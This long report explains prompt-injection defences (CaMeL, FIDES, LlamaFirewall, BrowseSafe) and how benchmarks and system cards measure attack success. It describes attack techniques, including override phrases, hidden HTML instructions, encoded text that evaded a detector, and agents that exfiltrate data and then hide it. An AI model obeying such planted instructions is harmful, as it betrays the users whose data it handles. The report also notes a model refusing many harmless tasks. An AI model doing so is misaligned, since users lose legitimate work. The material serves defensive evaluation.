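| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack in the benchmark worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so multi-CaMeL lowered its utility by about 20 points with no measurable security benefit. Any benefit would come from stopping attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show the model is immune, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. Whether CaMeL is worth using with a strong model therefore depends on how much a company values a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

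Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its utility fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 87.5% to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. Stronger models generally lose less, though the trend is uneven.

The researchers ran all these tests without security policies, because choosing policies would have meant "arbitrary choices among many possibilities". The 0.0% result therefore shows that planted text never achieved the benchmark's attack goals by adding steps to a plan. Stopping the false address for Dana requires a policy, so the result doesn't show that multi-CaMeL would stop it.

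### Research releases and deployed products

In *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026), McKerchar wrote that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. In February, Pignati, whose company also sells AI security, had found few convincing real-world uses of either design.

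The published designs of other products fit this claim. In Codex, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome, the model that chooses the actions also reads untrusted content, which CaMeL forbids. Gemini in Chrome comes closest to CaMeL because its critic does not read that content. None of these published designs includes information-flow control, though a company could be using it without saying so.

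LlamaFirewall offers the weaker guarantee but is further along in deployment. Chennabasappa and colleagues state that Meta runs it in production, though they don't specify the products or settings in their abstract. Developers can attach it to almost any agent. In the guide for Codex, this takes a short script and a few lines of configuration, while CaMeL would require replacing the agent loop.

A research release and a deployed defence give buyers different kinds of assurance. Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have released their code, so outsiders can check how both systems work, but these releases don't protect anyone who uses Copilot or Gemini. If a vendor describes its agent as "CaMeL-style", a buyer can ask whether the model that chooses actions ever reads untrusted text and which policies are switched on.

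### Obstacles to adoption

Someone has to write the policies and label the data. A company whose document system already records who may open each file could reuse those permissions as confidentiality labels. Integrity labels are harder to assign, because an email from a real customer may quote an attacker. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, as Costa and colleagues point out, but authentication doesn't make the message's instructions safe to follow. If the harness asks the user to approve every call that a policy denies, it brings back the stream of approval prompts that people stop reading.

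CaMeL also needs better documentation than most tools have. The trusted model writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool in both benchmarks. A fixed set of tools needs this work only once, but an agent that connects to new services every week would need it continually.

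Open-ended tasks are the hardest to fit into a program written in advance. A coding agent runs a test, reads the error and decides what to try next, and such a program can't anticipate every error. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the lost tasks failed because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen a result. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

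Filters performed worst on requests to do everything on a to-do list. These requests are also hard for FIDES, whose strict policies block many of them. If strangers can add items to the list, labels can't show which items the user would endorse, so the user has to check them.

Researchers are trying to extend information-flow control to less predictable work. *Flowsh* (2026) applies it to the shell, the program through which coding agents run commands, and other projects apply it to browser agents. For now, information-flow control best suits routine jobs, such as sending a weekly report to a fixed list of people, where the steps rarely change and a developer can write the policy once.

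## What do the public benchmarks measure?

The figures for LlamaFirewall and FIDES came from running a whole agent under attack, while other benchmarks test only a detector. Companies quote both kinds of result as evidence that a product resists prompt injection, but the detector tests don't measure how a whole agent behaves under attack.

In a detector test, researchers assemble a set of pages, some with planted instructions. The detector labels each page malicious or harmless, and the researchers count its errors without running an agent. In an end-to-end test, an agent works on a task that involves reading content with an attack planted in it. Researchers then check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task.

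For the forum thread with a planted comment, a detector test records only whether the detector flagged the thread. An end-to-end test records whether the private message appeared in a reply and whether the user got a summary. A detector may miss a comment that the agent's model would have ignored anyway. Even an excellent detector won't catch attacks that arrive through tools the agent's harness doesn't apply it to.

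*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes the b3 benchmark, which isolates the moments in an agent's run when an attack could take effect and tests how the underlying model responds. Researchers can compare models this way without building a complete agent, but they don't learn whether a later step would have stopped the attack.

### How Perplexity built BrowseSafe-Bench

In November 2025, Perplexity released BrowseSafe-Bench, a test for detectors, together with its own detector, BrowseSafe. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025, *BrowseSafe*) generated the benchmark's 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training detectors and 3,680 for testing them. They began with 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. They took text from real websites and wrapped it in HTML, using eight template styles. The pages imitate workplace tools, education, social media, entertainment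 and shopping sites.

Next they added distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble attacks. Ordinary websites contain many of these, such as hidden form fields that hold security tokens, or invisible text for screen readers. Without distractors, a detector could learn to treat any page with hidden text as malicious. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained without them memorised words that are common in attacks.

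About half the benchmark's pages contain planted instructions. There are eleven types of attack, including a plain order to ignore previous instructions, a fake urgent message from a chief executive, a "hypothetical" question and an order in a language other than English. Some instructions are hidden, for example in comments in the page's code. Others are in visible paragraphs, lists, tables or footers, where a language model rewrote the text to make the instruction fit the page. The wording ranges from explicit commands to a "stealth" style that avoids every telltale phrase.

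Nearly all the attacks are designed to get data sent to the attacker. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist a review planted only to make it buy overpriced flour.

### F1 and balanced accuracy

Recall is the share of malicious pages that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pages that really are malicious. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

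F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1. If half the pages are malicious, a detector that flags every page has an F1 of 67%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that the detector lets through. A detector that flags every page or guesses at random scores 50%.

These are the main results of Zhang and colleagues, with each general-purpose model at its best setting:

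| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 90.4% | 97.8% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.3% | 93.5% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 36.0% | 98.3% | 22.1% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 35.0% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 60.6% |

F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The Decoder reported F1 scores as detection rates, giving 91% for BrowseSafe and 35% for PromptGuard 2. BrowseSafe actually caught 84% of attacks, and PromptGuard 2 caught just over 20%. PromptGuard 2 checks only for explicit override attempts, so it misses many attacks but is nearly always right when it flags a page.

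Sonnet's score counts refusals as flags, and at this setting the model refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 pages. The detectors differ more in speed than in F1. Sonnet took at least 23 seconds per page with reasoning switched on, GPT-5 took about two, and BrowseSafe took less than one. Sonnet's delay is impractical for an agent that reads dozens of pages per task.

### Placements and distractors

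Zhang and colleagues also averaged the balanced accuracy of all the detectors for each kind of attack. The average was between 87% and 92% for instructions in hidden parts of a page, but only about 75% for instructions in rewritten paragraphs. It was similarly low for attacks in other languages (76%) and in the stealth style (75%). Rewritten footers had the lowest average, 69%, but that figure comes from 15 pages.

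Detectors are worst at catching instructions in visible text, which is usually all a stranger can add to a reputable site, for example by posting a review on a shop's page. Someone who owns a malicious site can hide instructions anywhere in its code.

In the most quoted result, average balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many detectors mistake a complicated page for a malicious one. They may be right, but accuracy stayed between 79% and 83% as the number of distractors rose from three to twelve, and it should have kept falling if distractors were the cause. The 44 test pages without distractors may have been easier for some other reason. There were also so few of them that a single page can move a detector's score on that group by about two points.

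### Training and testing on the same generator

Perplexity trained BrowseSafe on 11,039 pages from the same pipeline that produced the test pages, while GPT-5 and Sonnet had only a written description of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models they tested would match or beat BrowseSafe after the same training. BrowseSafe's four-point lead over Sonnet therefore measures the benefit of the training data and isn't evidence of a better design.

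The researchers retrained the detector several times, each time leaving out part of the training data and testing on that part. F1 was 93.5% on unfamiliar websites, slightly above the baseline of 90.5%. It fell to 86.3% on unfamiliar attack types and to 78.8% on unfamiliar placements, which is worse than GPT-5 and Sonnet did without task-specific training. This suggests that an attacker would gain more from putting an instruction in a new place than from inventing a new type of attack.

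Even the left-out pages came from the same generator, so attacks by real people could differ more. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a big collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over, and that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Perplexity's second benchmark addresses some of these problems. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except for an injection in one of them, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain topics or layouts. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection is one that a deployed browser agent encountered on a live website.

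GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model on this benchmark, with an F1 of about 91%, but it flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of them but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small new detector from Perplexity, did better than both. It reached an F1 of 98.3% and flagged 1.4% of clean pages when it read raw HTML. On two simplified versions of the same pages, its F1 was about 93% and it flagged 6–7% of clean pages. Perplexity again trained the detector on pages from the benchmark, so its lead, like BrowseSafe's, should be given less weight.

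### How many alarms are real

Of the 3,680 test pages in BrowseSafe-Bench, 1,835 are malicious. Hardly anyone browses a web on which half the pages are attacks, and precision depends heavily on that proportion. If *p* is the share of pages that are malicious, then:

share of alarms that are real = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

If one page in 10,000 is malicious, a detector with 90% recall and an assumed false positive rate of 5% would flag 90 of the 100 malicious pages in a million and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 0.18% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set that is half malicious, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

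BrowseSafe's false positive rate is lower than that. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to give 1%, but the precision and recall they published imply just under 2% on the test pages. At those rates, if one page in 10,000 were malicious, between 0.4% and 0.8% of BrowseSafe's alarms would be real, compared with 97.8% on the benchmark. Balanced accuracy stays the same whatever the mix of pages, but it also doesn't show how few alarms would be real, because it weights the miss rate and the false positive rate equally however rare attacks are.

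Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate may still be fair for long pages, because BrowseSafe splits them into chunks and flags the whole page if it flags any chunk. The detector's model card, Perplexity's *BrowseSafe*, gives a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the benchmark's longest pages, at about 80,000 tokens, would need five chunks. If each clean chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean page of five chunks would have a nearly 5% chance of being flagged. Chunking can also hide an attack whose parts are harmless until an agent reads them together. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

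The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. In Perplexity's design, the harness replaces the flagged content with a note that it blocked something, so the agent can change course and tell the user. The note omits the details of the attack in case they influence the agent. Borderline pages can go to a slower, more capable model for a second check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that recovers smoothly from false alarms could tolerate a false positive rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

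The data collection for BrowseSafe++ gives some evidence of how often alarms in a real product are correct. In just over a year, the deployed agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched simple text patterns, removed duplicates and had three AI models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. The models confirmed an injection in 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real. That is still far better than 0.2%, so either the classifier rarely flags clean pages or injections are more common than one page in 10,000. To tell which, we would need the total number of pages the agent read.

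### Lasso's test of BrowseSafe

In December 2025, the security company Lasso ran the released BrowseSafe detector on its own server, with no agent behind it, and attacked it (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025, *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*). An automated tool disguised malicious requests in various ways and wrapped them in HTML. The researchers counted an attempt as "hacked" whenever the detector marked the request as safe. This happened in 36% of attempts, most often when the disguise was a simple encoding such as Pig Latin. Adversa AI cites this figure in its rating of Perplexity.

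The BrowseSafe detector missed only 16% of attacks on its own benchmark, but encoded text is not among the benchmark's eleven attack types. In an interview for TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026), Oxenberg said that the detector does not convert content to a standard form before classifying it. He recommended decoding the content first, which ordinary code can do. He also argued that static benchmarks "decay fast" because attackers adapt once the benchmarks are public.

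The exact percentage means little because Lasso chose the mix of disguises, and using more or fewer encodings would have changed it. The text of its report does not give the number of attempts. Lasso also sells competing protection.

Dror and colleagues write that in almost every case the model also produced "content indicating that the attack succeeded". The detector should answer only "yes" or "no", so they may have let the model respond freely to the text instead of classifying it. If so, the 36% may not reflect how the detector performs when used as intended.

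The test also can't show how often attacks on Comet succeed. Dror and colleagues state that Comet uses BrowseSafe, but an encoded instruction that gets past this detector would hijack Comet only if the agent's model decoded and followed it and no later check stopped the action. The test provides no evidence that those later stages work.

Perplexity says the detector is one layer of defense. Zhang and colleagues designed it as part of a larger system, which might also scan the agent's tool calls for signs that an attack has already worked. They didn't test it on malicious images. The company was less careful in its launch announcement, which Dror and colleagues quote, and told developers there was "no need to build safety rails from scratch". Lasso's result counts against the announcement's claim but doesn't contradict the paper.

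The closest public evidence about the browser itself is the Trail of Bits audit. It took place months before Perplexity released BrowseSafe, so it can't show how much the detector helps.

Encoded attacks may be rare in practice. Chen and colleagues found encoding in only 17 of the 38,675 attacked pages in BrowseSafe++. But most of the attacked pages were collected because a classifier or a text pattern flagged them, and an attack that gets past both would be missing from the count.

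### Detecting an attack and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models on the same pages in separate runs. In one, the model classified each page. In the other, it carried out a user's task on the page, and another model judged whether it had followed the injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that page as an attack when classifying it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the page and also followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

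A model's score as a detector is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave as an agent. The result also suggests a defence: having the model classify each page before it starts work. This would have stopped many of the attacks that fooled Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 also flagged 21–28% of clean pages, so users would lose access to many safe pages.

The way researchers score an agent matters just as much. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put agents in a sandbox and counted an attack only if it met a goal they had fixed in advance. With the injections left as they were found, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2% of tasks. The tasks and set-up differed from those behind the 20%, but part of the gap probably comes from the stricter scoring: an agent can show signs of obeying an instruction without completing what the attacker wanted. (When the researchers let an attacker revise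 the injections, the rate rose to 31%.)

### AgentDojo and WASP

AgentDojo (2024) became the model for later end-to-end tests of agents that use tools. It has 97 user tasks, by VentureBeat's count. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text in the data that the tools return. AgentDojo scores separately whether the agent completes the task and whether the attacker achieves the goal. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes it as an environment to which researchers can add new attacks and defences. Meta and Microsoft have both used it to test theirs.

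The benchmark's original attacks are now too weak to distinguish between the best models. No attack worked against an undefended GPT-5.5 on the multi-agent version that Peters-Gill and colleagues built.

WASP, which Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025, tests agents that browse websites. The attacker plants instructions in public content such as a Reddit post or an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing code. WASP measures partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately from full completion. Suppose an agent obeys a planted comment and opens the user's account settings, but can't find the right button. The attack has hijacked the agent but done no harm yet, and a more capable model might have found the button. A low rate of completed attacks can therefore reflect the agent's limited ability, and may rise when the developer installs a better model.

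Later benchmarks define success differently. *WebTrap* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. It also measures how often the agent does this and then returns to finish the user's task. In those runs, the user would see a completed task and have little reason to suspect anything. The runs also count as successes for utility under attack, so a high utility score doesn't show that an agent resisted the attacks.

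*AdvSim2Real* (2026) measures only whether the agent completes the user's task despite a hostile page designed to prevent it. This is a reasonable test of whether attackers can disrupt an agent, but an agent that leaked a private message and then completed its task, such as summarizing a forum, would still get a full score.

### Attack contests

Some benchmarks get their attacks from people competing for prizes. Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the concealment requirement, the rates would have been the same or higher.

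In the earlier competition that Zou et al. analysed, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The researchers then built a benchmark from this material, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across the agents tested. The first figure is lower because it includes contestants' many failed attempts, while a benchmark drawn from a contest can concentrate on attacks that work. The chance that a user's agent will be hijacked on an ordinary day also depends on how many attacks it meets, so neither figure measures that chance.

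### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a current benchmark of agents doing office work. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services to businesses, started with GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks from OpenAI, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one kind of task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

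PromptArmor ran each test five times at medium reasoning effort and lists 22 models, including these:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

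The difference between the top and bottom of this list is far too large to be due to chance, but the margins of error for the two Gemini models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

Claude Opus 5's results vary widely with the test. No attack succeeded against it in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser test, but 10% of attacks succeeded on FrontierBreach. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and safeguards around the model. A buyer who wants an agent for office work would learn more from the FrontierBreach result.

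The leaderboard ranks models by attack success rate alone, so a model that refuses suspicious-looking work would rank higher even if it also refused a lot of legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks on AgentDojo, so this is a realistic concern.

PromptArmor also advertises that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than other benchmarks' attacks do. Harder attacks make a test more informative, and new ones were needed because AgentDojo's had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.5. But PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it gains customers when agents look vulnerable. Developers have the opposite incentive with their own agents.

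### Comparing the benchmarks

| Benchmark | Environment | Attacker | What counts | What is open | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Bench | Generated web pages, no agent | Generated instructions | Whether a detector labels the page correctly | Pages and detector | Zhang and colleagues, Perplexity and Purdue University |
| BrowseSafe++ | Rewritten web pages; some tests use an agent in a sandbox | Mostly injections found on live sites | Correct labels; in agent tests, the attacker's goal | Method; the paper describes sharing the injections | Chen and colleagues, Perplexity and two universities |
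| AgentDojo | Simulated email, banking, travel and Slack | Text in tool results | Attacker's goal and user's task, separately | Tasks, attacks and code | Debenedetti and colleagues, ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs |
| WASP | Websites in a test environment | Text in public posts | Partial and complete attacks, and the user's task | Tasks, attacks and code | Evtimov and colleagues, Meta |
| Gray Swan's contest | 41 scenarios with tools, code or a computer | People competing for $40,000 | Harmful action plus concealment | Results and method | Gray Swan, a security company |
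| FrontierBreach | Long office tasks | Attacks generated from real cases | Attacker's goal | Leaderboard and method | PromptArmor, a security company |

Readers can inspect every attack in the open benchmarks and rerun the tests on a new model. Zhang and colleagues complain that most of the tests in developers' system cards don't allow this, which makes it hard to track progress across companies.

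The end-to-end benchmarks in the table mainly compare models running in a harness that the researchers chose. None scores Comet, Gemini in Chrome or Claude in Chrome as a customer would use it, with the company's own permissions, detectors and confirmation prompts switched on.

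## How should a reported attack success rate be read?

Developers can test their own agents with every defence switched on, and some publish the results in system cards. Success rates can vary widely with the safeguards and the attacker, so an accurate figure quoted alone can make an agent look either safe or vulnerable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes results for an older model, Claude Opus 5. In a browser test, 2.09% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. On a set of 40 coding scenarios, 2.68% of attacks by one automated attacker succeeded, compared with 90.93% by a stronger one.

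### The tests in Anthropic's card

The card dates from September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model in November, but the September card is a good case to study because it describes the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards for each test. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
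|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Public contests | 37 | Up to 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding | Shade, an automated attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Shade with more training | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | Shade | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Professional testers | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The benchmark figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while the other figures are the share of all attempts that succeed. In the computer-use test, the agent clicks and types on a screen. Gray Swan ran the benchmark and also makes Shade. Anthropic developed the browser test itself and ran it in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

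In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspect what the agent reads. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer uses the unprotected version that produced the 2.64% rate. A customer who turns auto mode off still has the probes, but Anthropic gives no browser rate for the probes alone.

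Anthropic also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the probes or auto mode interrupted in these tests. The tables have no margins of error. Anthropic discusses the severity of successful attacks only for the browser results, where it checked them by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

### OpenAI's and Google's results

OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August 2026 with results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6.

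The direct rate is about 75 times lower, but someone worried about planted comments needs the indirect rate. That rate is an average over OpenAI's test environments, so it could combine results from a very safe email agent and a much more vulnerable coding agent.

Google attacks Gemini continuously with adaptive methods but gave no attack success rate for Gemini 3. Outside testers have measured some newer models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and PromptArmor tested two Gemini 4 models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* describes real-time screening that Google introduced with Argon, so any report of a rate for that model needs to state whether the screening was on.

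### The chance of success over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how far this formula can be from the truth. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates, and the formula's predictions follow from the rate for one attempt:

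| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The prediction is roughly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed within a few attempts, and further attempts mostly fail because the model resists nearly everything in the scenarios that remain.

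To allow for this, one can give each scenario its own probability, *pᵢ*, apply the formula to each, and average the results:

average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k* over all scenarios

This average is never higher than the simple formula's prediction, and it can level off well below 100%. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks fit this pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. For 200 attempts without safeguards, the simple formula predicts a success rate of almost 100%, but the reported rate was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%.

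Those two percentages are exactly 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the September card. If Anthropic also used 14 scenarios for Opus 4.6, then all 200 attempts failed in three of them, even without safeguards. If those three can't be broken and each attempt on the other 11 succeeds 22.7% of the time, the overall success rate is 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200, which matches the measured rates.

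The share of attempts that succeed can give a very different impression of a test from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. When the original version of Shade attacked Opus 5 on the coding tasks, only 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more to a company facing a persistent attacker.

The single-attempt rate is more useful for assessing an attacker who sends the same thing to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is 0.1%, and at that rate such an email would hijack one agent on average. But the thousand attempts are far from independent, because the agents run the same model and read the same email. Most such emails would probably hijack no agents, and an occasional one might hijack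 hundreds.

### Which model answered

The model named in a result may not be the one the attack succeeded against. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic first included this fallback in the injection tests in its September card.

On the coding tasks, the original Shade attacker almost always triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Of the attacks on Opus 4.8, 9.77% succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every success, so nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it must have worked. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test, again with no successful attacks.

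The misuse classifier thus seems to have made planted instructions more dangerous by passing them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. But the zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks. The classifier sent Opus 4.8 the attacks that looked most like hacking, and these may also have been the most effective.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also mattered in the browser test. Opus 4.8 answered in 11% of the attempts without safeguards, but 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against it. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs with it, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs without it. Fable 5.1's excellent benchmark result therefore rests on five successes, which provide little evidence for distinguishing one very low rate from another.

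The rate that includes the fallback is the right one for a customer, because attackers face the product as it runs. A researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic's training made the new model more resistant needs separate results for each model.

### When few or no attacks succeed

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

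upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of *n* attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is more than about 30. If the true rate were above that bound, a test of that size would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

In Perplexity's SPACE trial, no model reached the secret on the host machine. The upper bound on the true success rate is 2.7% if there were 108 attempts, or 2.5% if there were 118, as Goodtech reports. The trial provides fairly good evidence about the nine models as a group but very little about any one of them, because each made only 12 or 13 attempts. A model that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 21% or 22%.

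Anthropic's larger browser test made ten attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 110 environments with auto mode on, and all of them failed. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.27%. But attempts in the same environment are probably similar, so it is safer to count environments, which means an attacker with ten attempts might succeed in as many as 2.7% of similar environments. The Decoder reported an earlier test in which no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios, for which the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

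Small numbers also make it hard to compare models or safeguards. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. When Opus 5 ran without thinking (the reasoning a model does before it answers), the attacker broke four of 14 scenarios without probes and five with them. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the extra scenario is probably due to chance.

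These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. They put no limit on how well a new kind of attack might work, even if the test included a million attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive can matter more than anything else about a test. Nasr and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined this in *The Attacker Moves Second* by attacking twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks.

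The twelve defences included spotlighting, which Google uses in Chrome, and the detectors PromptGuard and PIGuard. Others relied on special training or on checks hidden from the attacker. Most of the original tests used fixed attacks, or automated ones too weak to challenge the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead built attackers that learn from failure. The attacker generally proposes some attacks, scores how close each comes to working against the defended system, and revises the best ones. Depending on the defence, the researchers used mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. They also ran a contest for human attackers. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

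The attackers had ample computing power, so these rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. They do show that the original near-zero rates were due as much to weak attacks as to strong defences. Ma and colleagues later found the same pattern in their own test of PIGuard.

Anthropic's two coding tests repeat the comparison on current commercial models. Gray Swan trained the original Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. It trained the stronger version for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The scenarios, and the 200 attempts at each, stayed the same. With thinking on, these shares of attempts succeeded:

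| Model | Original attacker | Original attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their rates. Opus 5 went from second best to worst. A buyer who chose Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 because of the original test would have chosen the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

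The probes greatly reduced the attack success rate in most cases, cutting it by four-fifths for Opus 5. They reduced it much less for Sonnet 5, perhaps because the attacks that fool Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes miss. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a realistic threat. Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices. This argument is good for an agent inside a company's private systems but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy, out of the victim's sight, and then plant only the attack that worked.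 They still wouldn't know exactly what the victim's project contains or what the victim will ask for, so a well-prepared attacker's real success rate probably lies between the two results.

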